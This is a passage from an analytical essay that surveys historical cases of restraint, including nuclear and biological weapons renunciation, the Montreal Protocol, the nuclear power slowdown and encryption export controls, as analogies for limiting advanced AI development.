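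Jonter gives four reasons why Sweden stopped pursuing a nuclear bomb: growing public opposition, a conflict between the civilian and military aims of the nuclear programme, American pressure, and a stronger international norm against the bomb. Money was a major part of the second reason. The United States offered cheap reactor fuel on condition that Sweden used it only for peaceful purposes, so keeping the option of a bomb would have meant continuing to pay for a more expensive domestic system.

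Domestic politics in Sweden gave the other pressures time to work. The governing Social Democrats risked splitting over the bomb, so the government banned research on building nuclear weapons but allowed research on defending against them. This let politicians postpone a decision for years while the public turned against the bomb. Bergenäs, in a history for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that the two kinds of research overlap, since knowing how a detonator works helps in defending against one. It is therefore hard to say exactly when the weapons work ended.

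It is less clear how much Sweden relied on American protection. Wennstrom says the United States promised a nuclear guarantee, while Bergenäs attributes the idea of such a deal to "some analysts". If there was a guarantee, Sweden gave up its own bomb partly because it could rely on American nuclear weapons. Protection by an ally is the closest substitute for having nuclear weapons, but it requires some country to keep them.

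According to Jonter's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019), Sweden signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as a non-nuclear state on 19 August 1968. The following night, Soviet-led troops began to invade Czechoslovakia. The treaty lets a member withdraw if events endanger its supreme interests, but Sweden stayed in and became a prominent campaigner for disarmament. Sweden responded to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine by applying to join NATO instead of restarting its nuclear weapons programme.

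### South Africa

South Africa went further than Sweden. It enriched uranium by a method of its own and built six nuclear weapons, with a seventh under way. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and decided that year to end the programme, and technicians took the weapons apart over the next two years. Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* dates the dismantling to the 1990s, while Bunk gives 1989. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993.

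Earlier foreign pressure had not ended South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The government called off the test under pressure from both, but went on to build its arsenal in secret. By 1989 it had less to fear from its neighbours, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola under an agreement signed the year before. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation and was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. Some observers suspect that his government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority successor.

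*Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021), which compares South Africa with Egypt, France and Pakistan, concludes that no single model explains such choices. Two of South Africa's reasons for giving up its weapons were the end of a regional war and the fall of a regime, which campaigners and diplomats cannot bring about at will. But South Africa's decision disproves the claim that a country will never give up a decisive weapon once it has one.

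Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on their territory in the 1990s, in return for economic and other benefits. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had the codes to launch the missiles, so it's uncertain whether keeping them would have protected it. Even so, governments considering giving up nuclear weapons will remember what happened to Ukraine.

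### How inspectors keep track of bomb material

Inspectors have a chance of catching a secret programme because the material for a bomb is hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium with 3–5%, and weapons designers usually want about 90%. Reaching that level takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges, or some other large and demanding process. The other main route to a bomb is plutonium, which takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant, so a government that controls enrichment and reprocessing can block both routes.

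Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they may use nuclear power, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

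The inspections work much like an audit. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count containers, weigh samples and check them against the records. The amount missing is the opening stock plus what arrived, minus what left and the closing stock. For example, if a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 82 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb.

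Measurement error makes it difficult to account for all the plutonium at a large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and tamper-proof seals to check that nobody moves material between visits.

Inspectors can only account for material they know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed its inspections while running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must disclose more and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium.

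The IAEA has the awkward job of both promoting and policing nuclear power. The United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s under a programme called Atoms for Peace. Lumen Learning's *Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook chapter, says the programme trained thousands of foreign scientists, many of whom later worked on secret weapons programmes. But *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civilian programme also makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect, and sanctions more painful, because the country has a nuclear industry to lose. The paper calls the fear that nuclear power would spread the bomb at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because that fear led policymakers to create most of these obstacles.

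Kennedy's warning of a world with 25 nuclear powers may have helped to prevent it. Although fear of a rival had helped to start the Manhattan Project, the prospect of so many nuclear powers led governments to build a system that made that outcome less likely. It is hard to know how much the system contributed, since alliances and cost also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons.

### What the strongest countries kept

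A fatalist can accept all of this and still say that nobody stopped the bomb. The United States built it in under four years. In 1946 the Americans proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. According to Lumen Learning, the plan had wide support but failed because the Soviet Union planned to veto it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the two countries went on to build large arsenals. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986.

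The total number of warheads had fallen to about 12,187 by January 2026, a drop of 83%. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the cuts came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, though officials often credit recent treaties. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads faster than others add new ones. The number available for military use is rising, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts it at 9,745, about 130 more than a year earlier. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. China's is growing fastest and has reached about 620 warheads.

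No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. The last one, New START, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) explains. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and the war in Ukraine then hindered efforts to restart them. When the treaty expired in February 2026, Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*.

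The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that President Trump turned down that offer. He wants a treaty that includes China, but China objects that its arsenal is far smaller. The three countries' leaders met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. By December they had not begun negotiating limits. In May, the NPT's members had failed for the third review conference in a row to agree on a final document. SIPRI warns that the nuclear powers' failure to disarm undermines the bargain that persuaded other countries not to build nuclear weapons.

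Dafoe's argument about competition fits this part of the record well. The most powerful countries got the most powerful weapon and kept it, although they left some designs unbuilt, such as a bomb that Edward Teller wanted to make 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Non-proliferation has had far more influence on who has nuclear weapons than on whether they exist. That influence is still valuable, because every additional nuclear power might start a nuclear war by mistake. But it offers little comfort to someone who thinks a single superintelligent AI could kill everyone, since limiting such systems to nine owners would not prevent that.

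### How the United States gave up biological weapons

The United States, the strongest country, was the first to give up biological weapons. Its army had been developing them since the Second World War, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and by the 1960s it could spread anthrax and several other diseases.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had helped show how DNA copies itself, spent the summer of 1963 working for the US government's arms control agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, he asked why the Army wanted to make anthrax, and an officer told him it would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason not to make it, because the United States already had nuclear weapons, which could destroy any enemy and which few other countries could afford. A cheap alternative would be most useful to America's enemies, he reasoned, and American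 research would show them how to make one.

Meselson's argument didn't depend on trusting the Soviet Union or having much concern for humanity. He presented it to officials over the next few years, and in 1967 he helped deliver a petition in which about 5,000 scientists asked President Johnson to review US policy on chemical and biological weapons. In January 1969 Henry Kissinger, who knew Meselson from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson sent him papers on these weapons while the government was reviewing its policy.

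On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The announcement did not make clear whether the Army could keep making toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Meselson argued that it should not, and Nixon renounced toxins too in February 1970.

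Meselson was one of several influences on Nixon's decision. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the review. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah in 1968, apparently from nerve gas, and many Americans were angry about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Officers also doubted that they would ever use weapons that act slowly and depend on the wind. But trials over the Pacific had suggested that biological weapons could work over huge areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them. Nixon could easily have cut the programme without ending it. Meselson probably did not cause the review, but he gave the people running it a good argument for ending the programme entirely, and he knew one of them well enough to be heard.

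### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty did not create an inspectorate. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

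Moscow had long resisted inspections on its territory. Western governments accepted a biological weapons treaty without them, partly because they thought the weapons had little military value and partly because compliance would be so hard to check. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a small stock can become a large one within weeks. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, and supporters of inspecting AI data centres hope to track chips in much the same way, but biological weapons require no equally scarce ingredient.

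The Soviet Union helped to write the convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 that claimed to make civilian medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's second-in-command before he moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. Inspections of American laboratories might have shown them they were wrong.

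In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government consulted Meselson, who had helped to end its own biological weapons programme. He came to find the Soviet explanation plausible and was wrong about the Soviet programme for years.

Meselson also settled the matter. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city, interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, with the military laboratory at one end. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994, estimating that less than a gram of spores might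 have caused all the deaths. President Boris Yeltsin had by then admitted that the military was responsible.

Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet programme. They might have visited a vaccine factory and seen only vaccine production, as they found only civilian research in Iraq. But regular visits would have made it harder to hide tens of thousands of workers, and after Sverdlovsk other countries would have had the right to send inspectors. The convention's members spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors.

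The Soviet violation is good evidence that a rival may carry on after others stop, as fatalists expect. But for about twenty years the Soviet Union had a huge biological arsenal and the United States had none, yet the Soviet Union gained no known advantage from it. This is evidence against the fatalists' other expectation, that a country that stops alone will suffer for it. The United States could stop safely because its nuclear weapons deterred an attack of any kind. It was also lucky that the secret Soviet weapons could be deterred, because it learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described it.

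## Government limits on CFCs, nuclear power and encryption

Governments have almost eliminated chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of gases used in refrigeration. When factories began breaking the treaty on these gases after 2012, scientists found out by measuring the air, whereas it took a defector to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. Governments' record with two other commercial technologies is different. Nuclear power slowed down in some countries and expanded in others, and governments lost control of strong encryption within a decade.

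### How governments phased out CFCs

Manufacturers adopted CFCs around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants, and later used them in spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and free their chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, then loses it to a lone oxygen atom and can react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

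Nobody had yet observed ozone loss. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the hypothesis, though it promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Other uses of CFCs kept growing. When the threat of further rules faded around 1980, DuPont wound down its search for substitutes.

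In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, before anyone had established that CFCs were to blame, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew stronger, they agreed to end production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Every country has since ratified the protocol, which is rare for a treaty, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

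Competition could have wrecked the Montreal Protocol, since a country that stayed out might have taken over the CFC business of those that joined. The protocol therefore barred members from trading CFCs with non-members and from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from those countries. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that, because of these rules, a country lost more by staying out than by joining once most large markets had joined.

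Poorer countries objected that they would be paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, and China and India joined the treaty within two years. Members agreed the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 at a meeting in Rwanda in November 2026, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026).

Barnett and colleagues argue that a technology is easy to constrain when people have substitutes that work about as well and cost little more. They are writing about nuclear energy, but CFCs seem to fit too, although in 1985 no substitutes were ready for most refrigerators and foams. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have alternatives in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to buy them. Companies developed the substitutes that made it cheap to comply with the treaty partly because they expected a treaty. Chemists already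 knew which related molecules were likely to work, whereas nobody has a comparable list of likely substitutes for superintelligence.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in some uses, do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments extended the Montreal Protocol to cut their use as well. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

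### How scientists caught illegal production

The most common use of CFC-11 was in foam. By 2006 countries were reporting almost no production of it, so the remaining emissions should have come from old foam and equipment and fallen each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had increased instead.

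Researchers can estimate CFC-11 emissions by comparing how much of the gas is destroyed with how fast its concentration falls. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about 1.7% of the world's CFC-11 each year. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration fell by only about 0.85% a year, so emissions must have been replacing about half of what was destroyed, or roughly 50,000 tonnes a year. Between 2015 and 2017 it fell by only 0.4% a year, so either emissions had risen or sunlight was destroying less of the gas.

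Several observations suggested new emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere, and the gap in concentration between north and south had widened by half. Other long-lived gases showed no similar change, so a general shift in the winds was an unlikely explanation. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with industrial gases from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, though they thought changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase.

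They also considered whether the gas was leaking from demolished buildings. That would have required old foam and equipment to release CFC-11 at twice the earlier rate, and American emissions, which should have risen first, were falling. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan are closer to the source. Instruments there recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012 (Science News, *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*). In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used weather models to trace the air to its origin. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted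 for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the source of the rest because large parts of the world have no suitable station nearby.

According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants and stepped up inspections. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions there had returned to their earlier level by 2019. NOAA, the American agency that runs many of the stations, reports in *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* that worldwide emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, in a single year. Up to 112,000 tonnes of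 extra CFC-11 may remain in eastern China, mostly in foam, and will leak out over the coming decades.

Other countries could detect cheating on CFC limits in China without sending inspectors, because the gas drifted across the border. But the cheating went on for about five years before anyone published proof of it, and an AI training run releases no comparable evidence into the air.

The protocol still has gaps. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-destroying chemical, more than a decade after the ban on most of its uses. Factories may legally use such chemicals to make others. Governments allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery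 of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are delaying the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the emissions and space debris together could delay it by as much as a decade, towards the 2070s.

The ozone layer is recovering, although the 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather. A NASA scientist quoted in the announcement estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000.

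### Why nuclear power slowed

Grace lists nuclear energy among the valuable technologies that she guesses people have slowed because of worries about safety or ethics. Barnett and colleagues agree that Americans "nearly ended" it, but say this was because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power were easily available. Construction nearly ended, but the United States still gets almost a fifth of its electricity from reactors and generates more nuclear power than any other country. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, and then ordered no more for about thirty years.

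US orders for nuclear reactors peaked in 1973 and collapsed soon afterwards, years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which people often blame for the decline. Demand for electricity had been doubling every ten years, but it grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made large projects expensive to finance. A group of public utilities in Washington state started five reactors, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two that it had cancelled. The accident may explain why utilities did not start ordering reactors again.

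Regulation was already getting stricter. In 1971 a federal court ordered the licensing authority to examine the environmental effects of each plant, and new safety rules followed a fire at an Alabama plant in 1975. The Three Mile Island accident led to many more. Engineers sometimes had to redesign half-built plants. Delay is expensive even when nothing needs rebuilding, because the owner pays interest for years before selling any electricity. Suppose a utility borrows $5 billion at 10% interest, in equal annual amounts over the construction period. It will owe about $6.1 billion at the end if the work takes five years, and about $8 billion if it takes ten.

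Public opposition hurt nuclear power most where opponents could use the regulations. After Three Mile Island, a new plant needed an approved plan for evacuating people living nearby. Suffolk County, on Long Island, concluded that no plan could work for the Shoreham plant and refused to take part in one. The plant cost about $6 billion and never sold any electricity.

Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in costs was avoidable. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs had risen sharply in the United States but much less in several other countries, and had fallen in South Korea. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive, which suggests that American institutions were at fault.

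In a sharp 2017 reply, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that the comparison used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if construction took one night. This leaves out much of the cost of delays. They also distrusted some of the data and thought it was misleading to include the early demonstration reactors. Grubler had earlier found that costs rose even in France, which had a single state-owned utility, standard designs and a government firmly committed to nuclear power.

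A third study, by Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) in the journal *Joule*, broke down American reactor costs by component. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, and safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. Some of that supervision may have been needed to satisfy regulators, so the study doesn't fully separate regulation from other causes. But regulation is unlikely to be the only cause of high costs. Two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, even though the government had simplified licensing before they were ordered.

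The slowdown in American reactor building is weaker evidence of deliberate restraint than it first appears. Slower growth in demand and rising costs would have stopped many of the planned reactors anyway, though regulation and protest made the fall in orders steeper. Austria is a clearer case, because its voters decided in 1978, by a margin of about one percentage point, not to open a reactor that was already finished. Germany closed its last three working reactors in 2023. But France built most of its reactors in the two decades after 1974, and China is building about half of the reactors now under construction worldwide.

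Such restraint can also do harm. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by 2009, mostly by replacing coal. By the same reasoning, countries that cancelled reactors and burned coal instead probably lost many lives.

Several countries have recently moved back towards nuclear power. In 2025 Belgium repealed a law that would have phased it out, and President Trump ordered regulators to decide on new reactors within 18 months, aiming to quadruple American capacity by 2050. Japan's largest power company restarted a reactor in January 2026, its first since the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money, plans to reopen it, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its output. Much of the new demand for electricity comes from AI data centres.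 The American target may be missed, since the United States has lost many of the engineers and suppliers it would need. But these decisions show that a society can abandon its restraint when demand rises, even after forty years.

### How encryption escaped control

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the United States classed encryption equipment as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. When companies began building encryption into ordinary software, the same rules applied to that software.

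The strength of a good encryption system depends largely on the length of its key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an eavesdropper may have to try them all. In the 1990s officials readily approved exports with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. A computer testing a billion keys a second would try them all in 18 minutes. With 128-bit keys, which American customers could buy, the same computer would need about 10²² years.

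In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong encryption for email. He hurried because the Senate was considering a bill declaring that the government should be able to obtain the plain text of people's messages. An acquaintance posted PGP on American computer networks, and people abroad soon had copies.

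The export rules suited cipher machines because only a few companies could make a good one, each one cost money, and a customs officer could stop a crate at the border. Anyone who had the encryption program PGP could copy it in seconds for almost nothing. If every user had passed it to one new person each day, a single copy would have become a million in 20 days. Officials would have had to stop the first copy because they could not recall the program after that, and the same is true of an AI model's weights once they are published.

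Foreign programmers didn't need American software, because the mathematics was published in journals. By 1999 a survey at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals because of rules that didn't keep encryption from anyone.

The government also tried to shape the technology at home. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. To make this possible, the chip started each call by sending a block of data that identified it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check on this block was only 16 bits long. Someone could try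 random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average, and then use the encryption without leaving investigators a way in. Few people wanted a telephone with a government key in any case, and the scheme had effectively ended by 1996.

Critics challenged the export rules in court. The rules exempted printed books but not the same text on a disk, so the government let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook containing encryption programs but not a floppy disk of the same programs. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which people abroad could scan and turn back into software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, argued that the Constitution protected publishing code as a form of speech. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 but then decided to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules.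 Companies could now sell strong encryption to most of the world after a technical review, and programmers could post open-source code online if they notified the government.

Barnett and colleagues cite this episode as proof that governments cannot hold back a useful technology. They write that the United States classified encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted mandatory backdoors through the Clipper chip, and that these efforts collapsed within five years. They are right that the efforts failed, but careless with the details. The classification was decades old by the 1990s. The government investigated Zimmermann for about three years but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. No law required anyone to use the Clipper chip, though critics suspected such a law would follow, and the FBI later asked for compulsory access. Clipper failed in about three years,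 but the export rules lasted almost nine years after the release of PGP.

During those nine years, companies such as Netscape shipped a weak version of their software abroad, and many customers never looked for anything better. Websites and browsers kept supporting the weak keys long after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many of them into using 1990s export-grade encryption, and then break it. The rules had not stopped determined people from getting strong encryption, but they had made millions of others less secure.

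## What the historical record can and cannot show

The atomic bomb and strong encryption are famous failures of control. Far fewer people have heard of the nuclear-powered bomber, which the United States spent 15 years trying to build before giving up. If people remember the technologies that arrived but forget the abandoned ones, they will think restraint is rarer than it is.

### Technologies that people forgot

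Matthijs Maas has listed about 160 possible cases in which people delayed a technology, refrained from developing it, or abandoned it after developing it. They include French hovertrains, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and several weapons. He says that many of the cases need much more analysis.

Radiological weapons, for example, scatter radioactive dust without a nuclear explosion. In *Death Dust*, Potter, Bidgood and colleagues found that the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all tested them, but found no evidence that any country deployed them.

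Edward Teller's 10,000-megaton bomb is also on the list. In July 1954 he told government advisers that his laboratory was designing it. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), the advisers were shocked, and one said the bomb would contaminate the Earth. The laboratory still worked for several years on a 1,000-megaton device meant to set the larger one off. It planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place.

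Engineers working on the nuclear-powered bomber got further, running jet engines on the ground with heat from a reactor. The programme had cost about $1 billion by the time it ended in 1961. *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that nobody had by then built a prototype or flown an aeroplane on nuclear power.

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that people remember new weapons and failed treaties better than technologies that were never built. He adds that when a government drops a project because of its risks, later observers often assume that it would never have worked. The history of radiological weapons supports his point about forgetting, since nobody had compared the national programmes before Potter and colleagues did. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of academic studies, criticises a similar habit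 among historians of technology, who concentrate on how technologies rise and neglect how they fall.

### Why a list of restraint can mislead

A search for examples of restraint will also turn up technologies that people dropped because they were useless or too expensive. All three weapons projects might have been dropped for those reasons. Three of the experts on radiological weapons told Kaplan, in an interview also titled *Death Dust*, that the weapons were hard to produce and maintain and came to seem less useful than nuclear and chemical ones. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted a treaty against radiological weapons only around 1978, about twenty years after both programmes had faded.

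Teller's bomb would have wasted most of its energy. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the bomb's power. A 100-megaton bomb reaches 2.15 times as far as a 10-megaton bomb and damages about 4.6 times the area, but weighs roughly ten times as much, so ten of the smaller bombs would destroy more for about the same weight. This inefficiency doesn't fully explain why nobody built giant bombs, because generals kept asking for them. In March 1963 the US defence secretary formally requested the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry. The treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere later that year made such weapons very hard to develop.

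People disagreed about the nuclear bomber even at the time. President Kennedy wrote that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. According to a student paper from the University of Wisconsin, General Electric, which was developing the engines, disagreed and blamed the lack of a military requirement for the plane. *The US Air Force's Bid to Develop Nuclear-Powered Aircraft* points to the growing accuracy of missiles, which could do the same job. Maas attributes the cancellation to both cost and risk, but risk seems to have mattered less.

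It can even be unclear whether people abandoned a technology. Maas writes that treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. But American forces stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before governments signed the treaty against it. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* describes how a public outcry led the US government to withdraw most of its funding, yet small-scale cloud seeding against drought continued.

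Early electric cars are a more disputed example. They sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States around 1900, and Maas says they declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Sceptics find it much more plausible that the batteries were too weak. Price also mattered. By 1912 an electric roadster cost $1,750, while a petrol car could cost as little as $650. The economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen estimated in 2021 that electric cars might have won if the electricity grid had spread 15 or 20 years earlier. If they are right, the outcome wasn't inevitable. But nobody decided to hold electric cars back, so the case is evidence of chance rather than deliberate restraint.

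Maas also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized this story of a country that had mass-produced guns and then returned to the sword. Later historians dispute it. David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that many farmers kept guns to protect their crops from animals. The shoguns licensed guns and restricted who could make them, but did not abolish them. The record still shows that a government at peace controlled guns for a long period and saw little reason to improve them.

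AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, uses a stricter rule. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology and gave it up out of concern for harm that would not directly affect them. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists just three cases that it has investigated: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

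Geoengineering is probably the clearest of the three. AI Impacts thinks it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over Sweden to test their equipment without releasing any particles, but postponed it after Swedish environmental groups and a council representing the indigenous Saami people objected (Harrison 2023, *Efficacy of AI Activism*). Harrison points out that universities are more sensitive to such protests than large companies are.

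### Do only decisive technologies count?

Barnett and colleagues are stricter still, arguing that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and that a fair test needs a technology with no close substitute.

This removes nearly every success. Coal could replace nuclear power, and other chemicals replaced CFCs. Cloned or edited children would take decades to give a country any advantage. Mirror bacteria have no known use, and the United States already had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. It also removes geoengineering, because a country that cools the planet cools it for its rivals too. Setting many of these cases aside is reasonable, since companies and governments expect far more from AI than anyone expected from cloning.

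But Barnett and colleagues don't hold their own examples to the same standard. They cite Catholic monarchs who censored printing but failed to stop Protestantism, and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded. The monarchs wanted to control what people printed, and Britain wanted to keep its machines to itself, so neither was trying to prevent the technology's development. The 1990s encryption rules were also mainly about who could have the technology. If failures must meet the same test as successes, nuclear weapons are almost the only case left.

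The history of nuclear weapons partly supports fatalism, since several countries built them and no great power gave them up. But hardly anyone in authority tried to prevent the first bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to discuss international control with the Soviet Union, and they turned him down. The Baruch Plan for such control came only after the bomb existed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to treat the plan's failure as a warning, though some also see those years as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. We can't tell from the plan's failure whether an earlier attempt would have failed too.

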